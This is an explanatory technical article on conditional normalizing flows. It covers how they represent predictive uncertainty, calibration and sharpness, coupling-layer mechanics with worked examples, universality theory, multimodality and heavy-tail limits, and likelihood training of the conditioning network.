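# Conditional normalizing flows: how they represent predictive uncertainty and when it can be trusted

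## What does a predicted distribution say that a single prediction does not?

A conditional normalizing flow is a neural network that predicts a probability distribution instead of a single value. Given an input c, such as the last few seconds of a car's motion, it produces a density p(x|c) over the possible outcomes x, such as the car's position three seconds later. It does this by passing simple random noise through an invertible map that depends on c. Researchers use conditional flows to forecast the movement of people and vehicles, sharpen images and infer the hidden parameters of scientific simulators. In these tasks the size and shape of the uncertainty can matter as much as the best guess, so a flow's usefulness depends on how accurately it predicts that uncertainty.

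### Two outcomes and their average

Suppose a car is approaching a T-junction. In 70 of 100 recorded cases like this one, the car turned left and was about 20 meters to the left three seconds later. In the other 30, it was about 20 meters to the right. A network trained to minimize squared error that outputs a single sideways position will predict 8 meters to the left, where none of the cars were, because 0.7 × (−20) + 0.3 × 20 = −8. The average squared error of that prediction is 336, compared with 480 for always predicting 20 meters to the left, even though the latter would be about right 70% of the time.

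Bishop (1994) showed in *Mixture Density Networks* that, with unlimited data and a flexible enough network, least-squares training returns the average outcome for each input. When an input has several correct values, their average is "not necessarily itself a correct value". A bigger network does not fix this, because it only gets closer to the average.

Aircraft pose the same problem. A flight arriving at San Francisco may turn left or continue straight, depending on runway assignment and traffic sequencing, which its past positions don't reveal. In *FlowATC*, Petit, Torun and colleagues (2026) trained a flow-based model on such traffic and compared it with a network of the same size that minimizes squared error. With one prediction each over a horizon of about two minutes, both did poorly, with an average position error of 1,314 meters for the flow and 1,305 meters for the squared-error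 network. When the flow produced 20 draws, the nearest of them missed by 391 meters on average. This measure favors any model allowed 20 predictions, and it ignores how plausible the other 19 were. Still, some draws came close to real flight paths that the squared-error network's single averaged path missed.

### Density, coverage and two kinds of uncertainty

A density is probability per unit of x. If each turn at the junction has a spread (standard deviation) of 2 meters, the density 20 meters to the left is 0.14 per meter, so a strip one meter wide around that point holds about 14% of the probability. A density can exceed 1, because only the total area under the curve has to equal 1. With a spread of 20 centimeters, the same peak would reach 1.4 per meter. "Conditional" means the density changes with c. If the car's left indicator is blinking, nearly all the probability should move to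 the left-hand peak. A sample is one outcome picked at random according to the density, so about 700 of 1,000 samples from the junction density would be left turns.

Coverage is the fraction of real outcomes that fall inside the regions to which a model assigns a stated probability. Suppose that, for each of 1,000 cars, a model marks out a region that should contain the car with 90% probability. If about 900 cars end up inside their regions, give or take ten or twenty by chance, the coverage is right. If only 780 do, the regions are too small and the model is overconfident, and if 970 do, they are too large and the model is underconfident.

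Calibration is the agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies at every probability level. It is a broader requirement than correct coverage at one level, because a model can have the right coverage at 90% and the wrong coverage at 50% (Haußmann, Winterhalder and Ubiali, 2026, *Uncertainty in Physics and AI*). Calibration and coverage both refer to averages over all inputs unless otherwise specified.

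There is also the question of where the uncertainty comes from. Aleatoric uncertainty is the spread that would remain for someone who knew p(x|c) exactly. At the junction it comes from the driver's choice, which the input does not reveal. People often call it irreducible, but it is irreducible only for a given choice of c: as *JUCAL* (2026) notes, measuring additional features can shrink it, and a camera that sees the indicator would do so here. Epistemic uncertainty is uncertainty about p(x|c) itself, which more data or a better model would reduce. (The split is not perfectly clean: *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (2026) proves that some ignorance survives any amount of further data of the same sort, yet disappears after one observation of a different sort.)

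A single conditional flow expresses only the aleatoric part of predictive uncertainty. Its density can look the same whether a prediction of "50% left" is based on 10,000 similar cars or on four. Van Katwyk and Bergen (2025), in *HybridFlow*, therefore treat the variance of a flow's samples as aleatoric uncertainty and add a separate predictor to estimate the epistemic part. Berry and Meger (2023), in *Normalizing Flow Ensembles for Rich Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty Modeling*, instead use an ensemble of flows and estimate the epistemic part from the disagreement among its members.

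### Calibrated but uninformative

A forecast can be well calibrated and still be nearly useless. *Probabilistic forecasts, calibration and sharpness* (Gneiting, Balabdaoui and Raftery, 2007) shows this with a simulation. In each of 10,000 rounds, the simulation draws a number μ, representing the current state of the weather, from a Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1. It then draws the outcome from a Gaussian with mean μ and variance 1. In the notation used for flows, μ is the input c.

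An ideal forecaster sees μ and predicts that second Gaussian. A "climatological" forecaster ignores μ and always predicts the long-run distribution of outcomes, a Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 2. "Hamill's" forecaster, named after its inventor, gives each task at random to one of three students. One student predicts half a unit too high, another predicts half a unit too low, and the third predicts too wide a spread.

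| Forecaster | Outcomes inside 50% interval | Outcomes inside 90% interval | Average width of 90% interval | Log score (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal | 51.2% | 90.0% | 3.29 | 1.41 |
| Climatological | 51.3% | 90.7% | 4.65 | 1.75 |
| Hamill's | 50.9% | 89.5% | 3.62 | 1.52 |

The forecasters have almost the same coverage, even though every forecast from Hamill's students is wrong, because the errors cancel in the average. The forecasters differ in the width of their intervals and in their log score, which is the average negative log-likelihood (log-likelihood is the logarithm of the density that the forecast gave to the outcome that occurred). The ideal forecaster's log score is 0.34 lower than the climatological forecaster's, which means that the ideal forecaster typically gave the actual outcome about 1.4 times as much density.

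Averaging also hides where the climatological forecaster goes wrong. Its 90% interval runs from −2.33 to 2.33 in all conditions, but contains 98% of outcomes when μ is 0 and only 63% when μ is 2. Anyone who relied on the 90% figure in unusual conditions, which are often the ones that matter, would be badly misled.

The same thing can happen to a conditional flow if its conditioning network, the part that reads c, discards the relevant information. The flow can still learn the overall distribution of x and pass a coverage test, but at the junction it would give 70% left and 30% right for every car, even those signalling right. *Probabilistic Recalibration of Forecasts* (2019) attributes the difference between the climatological forecaster and an ideal weather model entirely to the information each forecast depends on.

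Forecasts therefore also need to be sharp, meaning that the predicted distribution is concentrated. *The Murphy Decomposition and the Calibration-Resolution Principle* (2020) observes that sharpness alone does not make a forecast good, since a forecast with zero spread is perfectly sharp but may be far from the outcome. Gneiting and colleagues proposed making forecasts as sharp as possible while keeping them calibrated.

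### What the alternatives assume or cost

The simplest way to obtain a density is to have the network output a mean and a variance and to assume a Gaussian. This may be enough for a quantity with one peak and symmetric noise. It fails at the junction, where the best-fitting Gaussian is centered 8 meters to the left with a standard deviation of about 18 meters, so its density is highest where no car goes. Only 19% of its probability lies within 4 meters of either real endpoint, where about 95% of the cars are. Its central 90% interval is 61 meters wide and contains 96% of cars, whereas two separate strips with a combined width of 13 meters would contain 90%.

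Bishop's remedy was the mixture density network, which outputs the weights, centers and widths of several Gaussians. Two components would fit the junction exactly. In its simplest form, the network needs (d + 2) × m outputs for an outcome of d numbers and m components, and with enough components it can approximate any conditional density. But the designer has to fix the number of components in advance, a restriction that *CASPNet++* (2023) notes for such methods in traffic forecasting. Curved or strongly correlated shapes may also need many Gaussians.

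A diffusion model, which produces a sample by removing noise in many small steps, has no such limit on shape. But it takes more computation, and obtaining the density requires extra work. Petit and colleagues used 100 steps per trajectory for their diffusion model. Their flow-based model needed 20 because they trained it by flow matching, a method that fits the velocity carrying noise to data and computes no likelihoods. To estimate the density that either model gave to an aircraft's true position, they drew 50 samples and smoothed them.

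Flows of the original kind have a formula for the model's density at any x, and many also produce samples quickly. But every layer must be invertible and must change volumes in a way that is easy to compute, which rules out most ordinary network designs.

### Where conditional flows came from

*CacheFlow* (2025), a paper on predicting human motion, credits normalizing flows to work by Tabak and Vanden-Eijnden in 2010, Tabak and Turner in 2013, and Rezende and Mohamed in 2015. Trippe and Turner (2018), in *Conditional Density Estimation with Bayesian Normalising Flows*, applied them to the problem Bishop had posed. A neural network takes c and outputs the flow's parameters, so each input gets its own density. They also reversed the usual direction of the map, because evaluating the density of a recorded outcome would otherwise require a numerical search. They warned that maximum likelihood,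 the standard training method, tends to overfit models this flexible, and they placed a prior distribution over the network's weights to counter it.

Their outcomes had one or two dimensions. A year later, Winkler, Worrall and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Likelihoods with Conditional Normalizing Flows*, applied conditional flows to outcomes with thousands of dimensions, such as a sharp image reconstructed from a coarse one. The common approach treated pixel values as independent of each other once the input was known. Samples from such a model have uncorrelated noise, and its most likely image tends to be blurry. On images of 32 by 32 pixels, the conditional flow needed 3.01 bits per dimension to encode the true image, while a comparable independent-pixel model needed 4.00, so the flow assigned roughly twice the probability per color value. More recently, *Studying the Effect of Explicit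 Interaction Representations on Learning Scene-level Distributions* (2025) uses conditional flows to predict the paths of several people at once from their past motion and surroundings.

### Representing a distribution and finding it

Papers on flows often stress that these models can represent almost any distribution, meaning that some setting of the parameters comes as close as desired to the target. This does not show that a trained flow has found the right distribution, because its parameters come from an imperfect search using limited data.

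In *On the Universality of Volume-Preserving and Coupling-Based Normalizing Flows*, Draxler, Wahl and colleagues (2024) proved the claim about representation for affine coupling flows, whose layers rescale and shift half of the coordinates at a time. Earlier proofs had relied on maps that squeeze some directions almost flat, which *Universal Approximation for Log-concave Distributions using Well-conditioned Normalizing Flows* (2021) described as unsatisfactory given how people train flows in practice. Draxler and colleagues also showed that flows which keep volumes constant cannot represent all distributions. On a two-peaked example, even the best such flow gives both peaks the wrong density. Kong (2020), in *The Expressive Power of a Class of Normalizing Flow Models*, found that some basic flows are highly expressive in one dimension but may be limited in higher dimensions at moderate depth.

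Haußmann and colleagues distinguish the true density, the best density available within the model class, and the density that training returned. A universality theorem covers only the gap between the first two, so even a universal design is subject to errors from finite data and imperfect optimization. Conditional models are especially exposed to these errors because, as Trippe and Turner point out, users want distributions for inputs at which nobody has observed an outcome. The example of 100 cars "like this one" at the junction was a simplification. In real data, hardly any two cars share the same c, so the trained network has to generalize from similar cases.

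The results of Petit and colleagues show that a larger model can predict a less accurate density. When they enlarged their flow-matching model from 1.5 million to 7.1 million parameters, the average error of the nearest of 20 draws fell from 391 to 306 meters. Yet the estimated negative log-likelihood at the end of the two-minute horizon rose from 18.1 to 20.2, so the larger model typically assigned the aircraft's actual position about an eighth of the density that the smaller one did. These figures come from single training runs.

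## How does a conditional flow turn simple noise into a density for each input?

A conditional flow maps noise z to an outcome x = g(z; c), where c is the input, and its inverse is z = f(x; c). Applying g to random noise produces samples, while f recovers the latent code of a given outcome, from which a short calculation gives the density p(x|c).

### Conserving probability

Suppose the car at the T-junction has its left indicator on, and its sideways position three seconds later is Gaussian, with a mean 20 meters to the left and a standard deviation of 2 meters. A flow can produce this distribution from standard Gaussian noise with g(z; c) = −20 + 2z. It maps noise values between 0 and 0.1 to positions between −20 and −19.8, and no other noise values map there, so the two intervals have the same probability, about 4%. The interval of positions is twice as wide, so its density is half as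 high, 0.20 per meter compared with 0.40 per unit of noise.

The general rule comes from shrinking the intervals. If f is increasing, a strip of outcomes of width dx corresponds to a strip of noise of width dz = f′(x; c) dx. The strips hold equal probability, so p(x|c) dx = p_Z(z) dz, where p_Z is the density of the base distribution. Dividing by dx gives the change-of-variables formula:

p(x|c) = p_Z(f(x; c)) × |f′(x; c)|

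The absolute value keeps the density positive when the map is decreasing. The map only moves probability around, so the density integrates to 1 for every c, whatever numbers the network produces.

When x consists of d numbers, a tiny box takes the place of the strip. The derivative becomes the Jacobian matrix J, a d × d table whose entry in row i and column j is the rate at which z_i changes as x_j changes. Very close to x the map is almost linear, so it turns the box into a small slanted box. The absolute value of the determinant of J is the ratio of the new volume to the old one, and the formula becomes

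p(x|c) = p_Z(f(x; c)) × |det J(x; c)|

or, in logarithms, log p(x|c) = log p_Z(z) + log |det J|. If f consists of several layers, their determinants multiply, so the logarithms add.

Computing the determinant of an arbitrary d-by-d matrix is slow when d is large, because the number of operations grows with the cube of d. A color image of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 numbers, so each layer would need on the order of ten billion operations. But if all entries above the diagonal are zero, the determinant is the product of the diagonal entries. Many flows are designed to produce a matrix of this shape.

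### An affine coupling layer, step by step

The most common building block is the affine coupling layer. Violante, Franco and Manzoni (2026), in *POD-CNF*, use a conditional version to predict physical fields that depend on hidden parameters as well as on the input. To get from an outcome to its latent code, the layer works as follows:

1. Split x into two halves, x_A and x_B.
2. Feed x_A and c into a neural network, which returns a shift t and a log-scale s for each number in x_B.
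3. Keep z_A = x_A, and compute z_B = (x_B − t) / exp(s).

The exponential keeps the scale positive, so the layer never maps two outcomes to the same code. Inverting the layer is just as easy as applying it. Since z_A equals x_A, the network receives the same inputs and returns the same t and s, so x_B = t + exp(s) × z_B. This doesn't require inverting the network itself, so the network can have any design.

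Suppose, for example, that x has two components and that, for x1 = 3 and the given c, the network returns a shift of 1 and a scale of 2. Then z2 = (x2 − 1)/2. The coupling layer leaves x1 unchanged, so a further step subtracts an amount that depends only on c. Here that amount is 2, so z1 = x1 − 2. The outcome (3, 5) therefore has the latent code (1, 2).

The log-density of a standard two-dimensional Gaussian at (1, 2) is −ln(2π) − (1² + 2²)/2, or −ln(2π) − 2.5. The Jacobian matrix has the rows (1, 0) and (k, ½), where k is the rate at which z2 changes with x1. Because x1 passes through a neural network, k may be complicated, but it is multiplied by 0 in the determinant, which is 1 × ½ − 0 × k = ½. The log-density of the outcome is therefore −ln(2π) − 2.5 − ln 2, about −5.03, which corresponds to a density of 0.0065. The −ln 2 term appears because a scale of 2 spreads the probability over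 twice the area.

Sampling reverses the steps. If the noise is (1, 2), then x1 = 1 + 2 = 3. The network receives 3 and c, returns 1 and 2 again, and x2 = 1 + 2 × 2 = 5.

The same outcome can have a different density under a different input. If c′ gives x1 a shift of 3, and x2 a shift of 5 and a scale of 1, then (3, 5) has the latent code (0, 0) and a density of 0.159, about 24 times its density under c.

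One such layer is limited because x2 always has a Gaussian distribution given x1 and c. Flows therefore stack many layers and change which half stays fixed. *STARFlow* (2025), a paper on generating images, works out how many blocks are needed in a related design where each coordinate depends on the ones before it. One block makes each coordinate Gaussian given the earlier ones. Two blocks with opposite orderings remove this restriction for all but one coordinate, and a third block removes it completely.

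This doesn't work if the outcome is a single number, because a single number can't be split. Any series of shifts and rescalings of one number is equivalent to a single shift and rescaling, so the distribution stays Gaussian for every c. A flow that predicts only the sideways position at the junction needs a more flexible function to produce any other shape.

### Other architectures

A spline flow replaces the straight line (x − t)/exp(s) with an increasing curve made of several pieces. A network outputs the points where the pieces meet, called knots, and the slopes there. In *Flexible Selective Inference with Flow-based Transport Maps* (2025), the conditional flow's network takes c as its input. Draxler and colleagues explain that splines need fewer layers because an affine layer can correct only the mean and variance of each coordinate's distribution given the fixed half, while a spline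 can also correct the rest of the distribution's shape. The gain is small if these distributions are already close to Gaussian, which may be why affine layers do well on images.

An autoregressive flow takes the splitting to its limit, treating the coordinates one at a time. *Conservative neural posterior estimation via distributionally robust training* (2026) gives the formula for a common type, which in the notation used here is

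z_i = (x_i − μ_i) / σ_i

where a network computes μ_i and σ_i from x_1, …, x_{i−1} and c. The Jacobian matrix is again triangular. When x is known, the network can compute every μ_i and σ_i at the same time, so the density takes one pass. Sampling is slower, because x_1 has to exist before the network can compute the shift for x_2, and so on through all d coordinates. (Building the flow in the opposite direction swaps the two costs.) *Calorimeter Shower Superresolution with Conditional Normalizing Flows* (2026) describes coupling layers as giving up a little expressiveness for much faster parallel computation.

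A continuous flow has no separate layers. A network v(x, t, c) gives the velocity of a point at time t, and the point drifts from noise at time 0 to an outcome at time 1. Two paths with the same velocity field never meet, so following the velocity backwards recovers the noise exactly, apart from numerical error. The network needs no special structure beyond smoothness. Its density formula replaces the determinant with an integral:

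log p(x|c) = log p_Z(z) − ∫ tr(∂v/∂x) dt

The trace, tr, is the sum of the diagonal entries of the velocity's Jacobian matrix. It measures how fast neighboring points are spreading apart, and density falls where they spread. *Tail Annealing for Heavy-Tailed Flow Matching* (Pachebat, 2026) draws a sample in 100 small steps, each with one evaluation of the network. Computing the likelihood requires a more accurate solver and, at each step, an estimate of the trace from 10 random vectors. In one of the paper's tests, varying the number of sampling steps between 10 and 500 changed the error by less than 5%, so the number of steps may matter less for sampling than one would expect.

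| Architecture | Expressiveness | Cost of a sample | Cost of a log-likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|
| Affine coupling | Each layer only shifts and rescales, so complicated shapes take many layers | One pass | One pass |
| Spline coupling | One layer can already produce several peaks | One pass, with more arithmetic | One pass, with more arithmetic |
| Autoregressive | Each coordinate depends on all earlier ones | d passes in sequence | One pass |
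| Continuous | Any smooth velocity network | Often tens or hundreds of network evaluations | As many or more, plus a trace at each step |

*Revisiting Unbiased Implicit Variational Inference* (2025) uses affine coupling because drawing samples and computing likelihoods take the same amount of computation. Violante and colleagues chose it over continuous flows because they needed many samples quickly. In one test, their flow took less than 2 milliseconds per simulated field, while the numerical solver it replaced took about a second.

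The formula gives the density at a point, but the probability of a region, such as "the car ends up on the left", is an integral of that density. Users normally estimate it as the fraction of samples that fall in the region. If the flow assigns the region a probability of 70%, an estimate from 10,000 samples has a standard error of about half a percentage point. More samples reduce this error but not errors in the flow itself.

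The most likely outcome is also hard to find. Lu and Huang (2020), in *Structured Output Learning with Conditional Generative Flows*, searched for the point of highest density, but the search took thousands of iterations and often ended at a lower local maximum. They averaged 10 samples instead. This worked for outlining objects in images, but at the junction, averaging would again predict that the car drives straight ahead into the wall.

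### Where the input enters

The input can affect the base distribution, the layers or both. Winkler and colleagues used it in both to sharpen images. A large conditioning network turned c into features, which smaller networks used to set the mean and variance of the Gaussian noise. The coupling layers also received these features, alongside the fixed half of the coordinates. Partway through, the flow set aside some coordinates and modeled them with a Gaussian whose mean and variance depended on c and on the remaining coordinates.

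Lu and Huang went further and let c determine the parameters of every layer. Besides coupling layers, their flow contains layers that rescale all the coordinates and layers that mix them by multiplying with a matrix W. A network computes the scales and W from c. The term log |det W| then differs between inputs, but it still takes little compute because W is small. As with the shift and scale networks, the conditioning network needs no inverse, because c stays the same in both directions. It can be any differentiable network, so the same kind of flow can be conditioned on the output of an image network or a traffic model. In a continuous flow, c is another input to the velocity network.

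Using c only in the base distribution is usually too limiting. Suppose a fixed map turns standard Gaussian noise into the 70–30 distribution at the junction, and c can only move the center of the noise. When the indicator is blinking, 99% of the probability should be on the left. Moving the center from 0 to −2 would achieve this, but it would also push the left-hand peak almost 4 meters too far out. Narrowing the noise as well could keep the peak in place, but would make it about half as wide as it should be. If c also changes the layers, the flow can set the weight, position and width of each peak separately.

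### What the universality proofs guarantee

The guarantee a universality proof provides depends on the measure of closeness used. Teshima, Ishikawa and colleagues (2020) proved in *Coupling-based Invertible Neural Networks Are Universal Diffeomorphism Approximators* that affine coupling flows are universal, which had been an open question. A year later, Koehler and colleagues proved that three coupling layers are enough.

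Koehler and colleagues used the Wasserstein distance, which is the smallest average distance that probability must be moved to turn one distribution into the other. This distance can be small even when the density is badly wrong. Suppose the true density is uniform over a one-meter stretch of road, and a model divides the stretch into one-millimeter strips whose densities alternate between twice the true value and zero. The Wasserstein distance is less than a millimeter, but half of real outcomes fall where the model's density is zero.

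Draxler and colleagues noticed that the three-layer construction changes volumes by the same factor everywhere. Flows with this property cannot match every density. Their own proof builds a flow one layer at a time. Each step rotates the data and then adds a coupling layer that gives one half of the coordinates a mean of 0 and a variance of 1 for every value of the other half. If no rotation leaves anything to correct, the data must have become standard Gaussian noise, and the inverse of all the steps is the desired flow. The proof does not establish how many layers are needed for a given accuracy. It also uses its own measure of progress instead of the usual training loss. Draxler and colleagues expect convergence in that loss as well, and saw it in an experiment, but did not prove it.

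These theorems concern a single distribution, but a conditional flow must represent one for every c. Violante and colleagues found no suitable theorem for that case, so they proved one. They assume that the inputs lie in a closed and bounded set, that all outcomes lie in a bounded region, and that p(x|c) changes gradually with c. In the proof, they cover the set of inputs with small patches, choose a separate three-layer flow for the center of each patch, and build networks that switch between these flows as c changes.

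This theorem builds on the result of Koehler and colleagues, so it also uses the Wasserstein distance, and it averages over inputs. It therefore guarantees that samples can land in roughly the right places for typical inputs, but it guarantees little about the density at a particular outcome or about rare inputs.

Two other results address the density more directly. *Universality of parametric Coupling Flows over parametric diffeomorphisms* (2022) proves that coupling flows can approximate a smooth invertible map that depends on a parameter, along with the map's derivatives. Since the Jacobian determinant is computed from first derivatives, the flow should also approximate the density wherever such a map exists. *Universal Learning of Stochastic Dynamics for Exact Belief Propagation* (2025) proves that conditional flows made of Bernstein polynomials, which are easy to constrain to be increasing,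 can approximate any conditional distribution.

### Thin bridges between separate outcomes

Even a universal flow can only approximate a distribution that consists of two separate pieces. Gaussian noise covers the whole line without gaps, and a continuous map sends a connected set to a connected set, so the flow's possible outcomes also form a connected set. The flow must therefore place a small amount of probability in the gap between the two pieces.

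The two Gaussian peaks at the junction overlap very slightly, so an exact map exists, but it would have to stretch the noise by a factor of about 10²² at the center of the road. The 20 meters in the middle should hold less than a millionth of the probability. If a trained network can stretch the noise by at most 1,000 meters per unit, it needs at least 0.02 units of noise to cross that gap. If it also keeps the 70–30 split, the gap gets at least about 0.7% of the probability. With a maximum stretch of 100, the gap gets at least about 7%.

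*Amortized Inference of Multi-Modal Posteriors using Likelihood-Weighted Normalizing Flows* (Baruah, 2025) gives the same explanation and shows the effect in experiments. The flows had no input c, and each learned one fixed distribution in two or three dimensions. With a Gaussian base, the learned density was indistinguishable from the target when the target had one peak, but had visible bridges between the peaks when the target had two or three. Training did little to remove them. In the junction example, a bridge holding 0.7% of the probability raises the average negative log-likelihood by only about 0.007, because real outcomes almost never fall there and the peaks lose almost no probability. In Baruah's tests, flows with and without clear bridges ended with nearly identical losses.

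It is less clear how general the problem is. Draxler and colleagues proved that flows with a constant change of volume have exactly as many peaks as their base distribution, but in their example an ordinary coupling flow separated two peaks well. Continuous flows face the same constraint in principle. *Multimodal Scientific Learning Beyond Diffusions and Flows* (2026) reports that a conditional flow trained by flow matching separated the peaks poorly, and warns that a bridge between them may cover physically impossible states, such as a particle inside a barrier.

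*Learned harmonic mean estimation of the marginal likelihood for multimodal posteriors* (2026) adopts flow matching to remove the bridges of probability that layered flows leave between peaks. In *Neural Architectures for Amortized Bayesian Inference* (2026), a conditional flow trained with flow matching placed probability on all eight peaks of its target. These findings are compatible, because finding every peak is easier than emptying the space between them, and a plot of samples will hardly show a bridge that holds one sample in a thousand.

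The most direct remedy is to start with noise that already has separate peaks. Laplante's *A Post-Processing Conformal Prediction Approach for Conditional Coverage via Pivotal Scores* (2026) notes that people typically choose a Gaussian base only for convenience and numerical stability, so the theory allows other choices. Baruah used a mixture of Gaussians instead. For a two-dimensional target with three peaks, three components cut the Wasserstein distance from 0.135 to 0.079, which is as small as the distance between two samples from the same distribution. Two components raised it to 0.237, possibly because one component had to stretch across two peaks.

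That is awkward for a conditional flow, because the number of peaks usually depends on c. For example, a car may have three options at a junction but only one on a highway. A conditioning network could set the mixture weights for each input, but Baruah's experiments do not test this.

*Super-Level-Set Regression* (2026) instead trains several conditional flows side by side, each outlining part of the predicted region, so the region can consist of separate pieces. The method is designed to produce regions with a chosen coverage rather than a full density.

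### Light tails

A flow that starts from Gaussian noise can also make extreme outcomes far too unlikely if its map is Lipschitz, meaning that it never stretches distances by more than some fixed factor L. An outcome at distance r from g(0; c) then requires noise at least r/L from zero, and the probability of such noise falls very quickly as r grows. With L = 10, an outcome 100 units away needs noise at least 10 standard deviations from zero, which has a probability of about 10⁻²³. In fields such as finance and insurance, however, the chance of exceeding r may fall only as fast as 1/r², so an outcome beyond 100 would occur once in 10,000 cases.

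Pachebat credits Jaini and colleagues with proving in 2020 that applying a Lipschitz map to light-tailed noise always gives light-tailed output, meaning roughly that extreme values become rare at least exponentially fast. Adding layers does not produce heavy tails, because a stack of Lipschitz layers is still Lipschitz. Diffusion models have the same limitation, according to *Financial Tail Risk Beyond Lipschitz Continuity via Semi-Discrete Optimal Transport* (2026), because each denoising step is Lipschitz.

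Affine coupling layers can give the output heavier tails than the noise. If x1 = z1 and x2 = z2 × exp(z1), the tail of x2 is heavier than any exponential but lighter than any power of r. However, designers often limit the scale to keep training stable. Violante and colleagues pass the log-scale through a function that stays between −1 and 1, so a layer can stretch a coordinate by a factor of at most about 2.7, and the tails stay light.

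*Generalizing Score-based generative models for Heavy-tailed Distributions* (2026) proves that flows can learn heavy-tailed distributions, under assumptions about both the flow and the target. This need not contradict the point above, because the proof builds on a result that training approaches the best member of a model family, and the best member has light tails if every member does.

One remedy is again to change the noise. Jaini and colleagues used a Student-t distribution, which looks like a Gaussian with heavier tails. *Lévy-Flow Models* (2026), written for financial risk, argues for base distributions whose tail behavior is known exactly. This approach works less well when only some coordinates have heavy tails. The sum of a heavy-tailed and a light-tailed number is heavy-tailed, so layers that mix coordinates spread the heavy tails to all of them. *Stick-Breaking Mixture Normalizing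 Flows with Component-Wise Tail Adaptation for Variational Inference* (2025) finds that this happens even when each coordinate of the noise has its own tail weight.

The alternative is to keep Gaussian noise and add a step that is not Lipschitz. Hickling and Prangle put this step at the output of the flow and fit it to an estimate of how heavy the tails are. Pachebat transforms the data before training, replacing each heavy-tailed coordinate x with sign(x) × log(1 + |x|). If the chance that x exceeds r falls as 1/r², the chance that the transformed value exceeds y falls roughly as exp(−2y), a tail that an ordinary flow can model. Inverting the transformation after sampling restores the heavy tails. By the change-of-variables formula, the transformation subtracts log(1 + |x|) from the log-density for each transformed coordinate.

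Pachebat compared the three remedies on artificial data with up to 100 dimensions, in which 70% of the coordinates had heavy tails. The table shows the results for 100 dimensions. A tail index of 1.5 means the chance of exceeding r falls as 1/r^1.5, so a lower index means heavier tails.

| Remedy | Median error, tail index 1.5 | Runs with an error above 1, tail index 1.5 | Median error, tail index 2.5 |
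|---|---|---|---|
| Logarithm of the data | 0.53 | 2% | 0.11 |
| Tail step at the output | 0.92 | 46% | 0.13 |
| Student-t noise | 3.32 | 59% | 0.23 |

The errors are Wasserstein distances for the heavy-tailed coordinates. For the light-tailed coordinates, the tail step at the output was more accurate than the logarithm. The comparison may also favor the logarithm for a reason unrelated to tails, because Pachebat combined it with a continuous flow trained by flow matching, while the competing methods used other kinds of flow.

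None of these flows had an input. In a conditional flow, the tail weight may depend on c, as when a market moves from a calm period into a crisis. With Student-t noise, the conditioning network would have to predict the tail weight for each input, which is hard to learn from a handful of extreme cases. Taking logarithms avoids that estimate, though someone must first decide which coordinates to transform. Converting back from the logarithmic scale magnifies errors, so a mistake of 0.1 becomes a mistake of about 100 for an outcome near 1,000. This matters if a decision depends on how bad the worst cases are.

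## How are the flow and its conditioning network trained together?

A conditional flow learns from pairs (c, x) of an input and the outcome that followed it. The pairs contain no labels for the right latent code or spread. The flow and the conditioning network learn both as training adjusts their parameters together to lower a single loss.

### The likelihood loss

The usual loss is the average negative log-likelihood of the recorded outcomes. Zeng, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-aware Multi-fidelity Closure via Conditional Normalizing Flows*, write it out for a flow that corrects a cheap fluid simulation, where c is the cheap result and x the accurate one. With a standard Gaussian base distribution, the change-of-variables formula gives

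L = (1/N) Σ [ ½‖z_i‖² − log |det J(x_i; c_i)| ] + constant, where z_i = f(x_i; c_i)

Here N is the number of pairs and ‖z_i‖² is the sum of the squared components of the latent code. This term is small when outcomes land near the center of the noise distribution. The flow could make it zero by squeezing every outcome to that center, but that would shrink the determinant and raise the second term.

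### One training step

A single-layer flow, z = (x − μ)/σ, can model the sideways position x of a car at the T-junction. In this example, the car signaled left and ended up 21 meters to the left.

1. The conditioning network reads c and returns a list of features. A small network inside the flow turns these into a center μ = −18 and a spread σ = 4.
2. The inverse map gives the latent code, z = (−21 + 18)/4 = −0.75.
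3. The Jacobian is 1/σ, so the loss without its constant is ½ × 0.75² + ln 4, or about 1.67.
4. The chain rule gives the derivatives of the loss, which are −z/σ = 0.19 for μ and 1 − z² = 0.44 for ln σ. Both are positive, so the loss falls if the center moves left and the spread narrows.
5. The chain rule continues backwards through the small network and the features to every weight in the conditioning network. The optimizer then changes all the weights slightly in the direction that lowers the loss.

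*Two-way Guidance* (2026) describes the same path for an autoregressive flow, where one backward pass updates both networks. Winkler and colleagues trained for 200,000 steps, each averaged over 64 pairs. In their model, the conditioning network's features enter every coupling layer, so the network receives the sum of the derivatives from all the layers. Training only uses the map from outcomes to latent codes, so slow sampling doesn't slow it down.

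The derivative 1 − z² shows how the flow learns a spread without labels for it. A car that ends up within one σ of the predicted center makes the prediction narrower, and one that ends up further away makes it wider. For a car 28 meters to the left, the derivative would be −5.25, a much stronger push toward a wider prediction. The pushes cancel when z² averages 1, which happens when σ matches the typical distance between outcomes and the predicted center.

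### What the conditioning network learns to keep

Because the loss depends on the whole density, the conditioning network can lower it by keeping information that has no effect on the average outcome. Suppose slow and fast cars are equally common and have the same average position, but the standard deviation is 1 meter for slow cars and 4 meters for fast ones. If the features omit speed, the best single σ is about 2.9 meters. Including speed lowers the average loss of the one-layer flow by 0.38, but it would not lower a squared-error loss.

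In *Neural Estimation of Summary Statistics for Simulation-Based Inference with Non-Asymptotic Guarantees*, Li and Tang (2026) prove a general version of this. If the density model is expressive enough and data are unlimited, joint training selects the features for which p(x|features) is closest to p(x|c) on average. They also prove that no density model using a given set of features can do better on average than the true p(x|features), so a better flow cannot compensate for information the features have lost.

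The conditioning network must output enough features to hold the relevant information in c. Some earlier methods summarized c only by an estimate of the average outcome, which Li and Tang say can be inadequate when the relevant information has more dimensions than x. They use two features for each component of x. Kühmichel, Olischläger and colleagues (2026) recommend at least two to four per component in *BayesFlow 2*, a paper on software for this kind of training.

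Both the theorem and the loss concern averages, so rare inputs have little influence. If a detail matters for one car in 1,000, and using it raises that car's log-likelihood by 1, the average loss falls by only 0.001. The conditioning network may learn such a detail late in training or not at all.

### Why the true density is the optimum

With unlimited data, the average loss of a model q(x|c) splits into two parts:

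E[−log q(x|c)] = E_c[ KL( p(·|c) ‖ q(·|c) ) ] + E_c[ H( p(·|c) ) ]

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average of log(p/q) over outcomes drawn from the true density p, where q is the model's density. It is never negative and is zero only when the two densities agree. H is the entropy of the true density, which measures its spread and does not depend on the model. Lowering the loss therefore lowers the average divergence, and the best possible model matches the true density for essentially every input that occurs.

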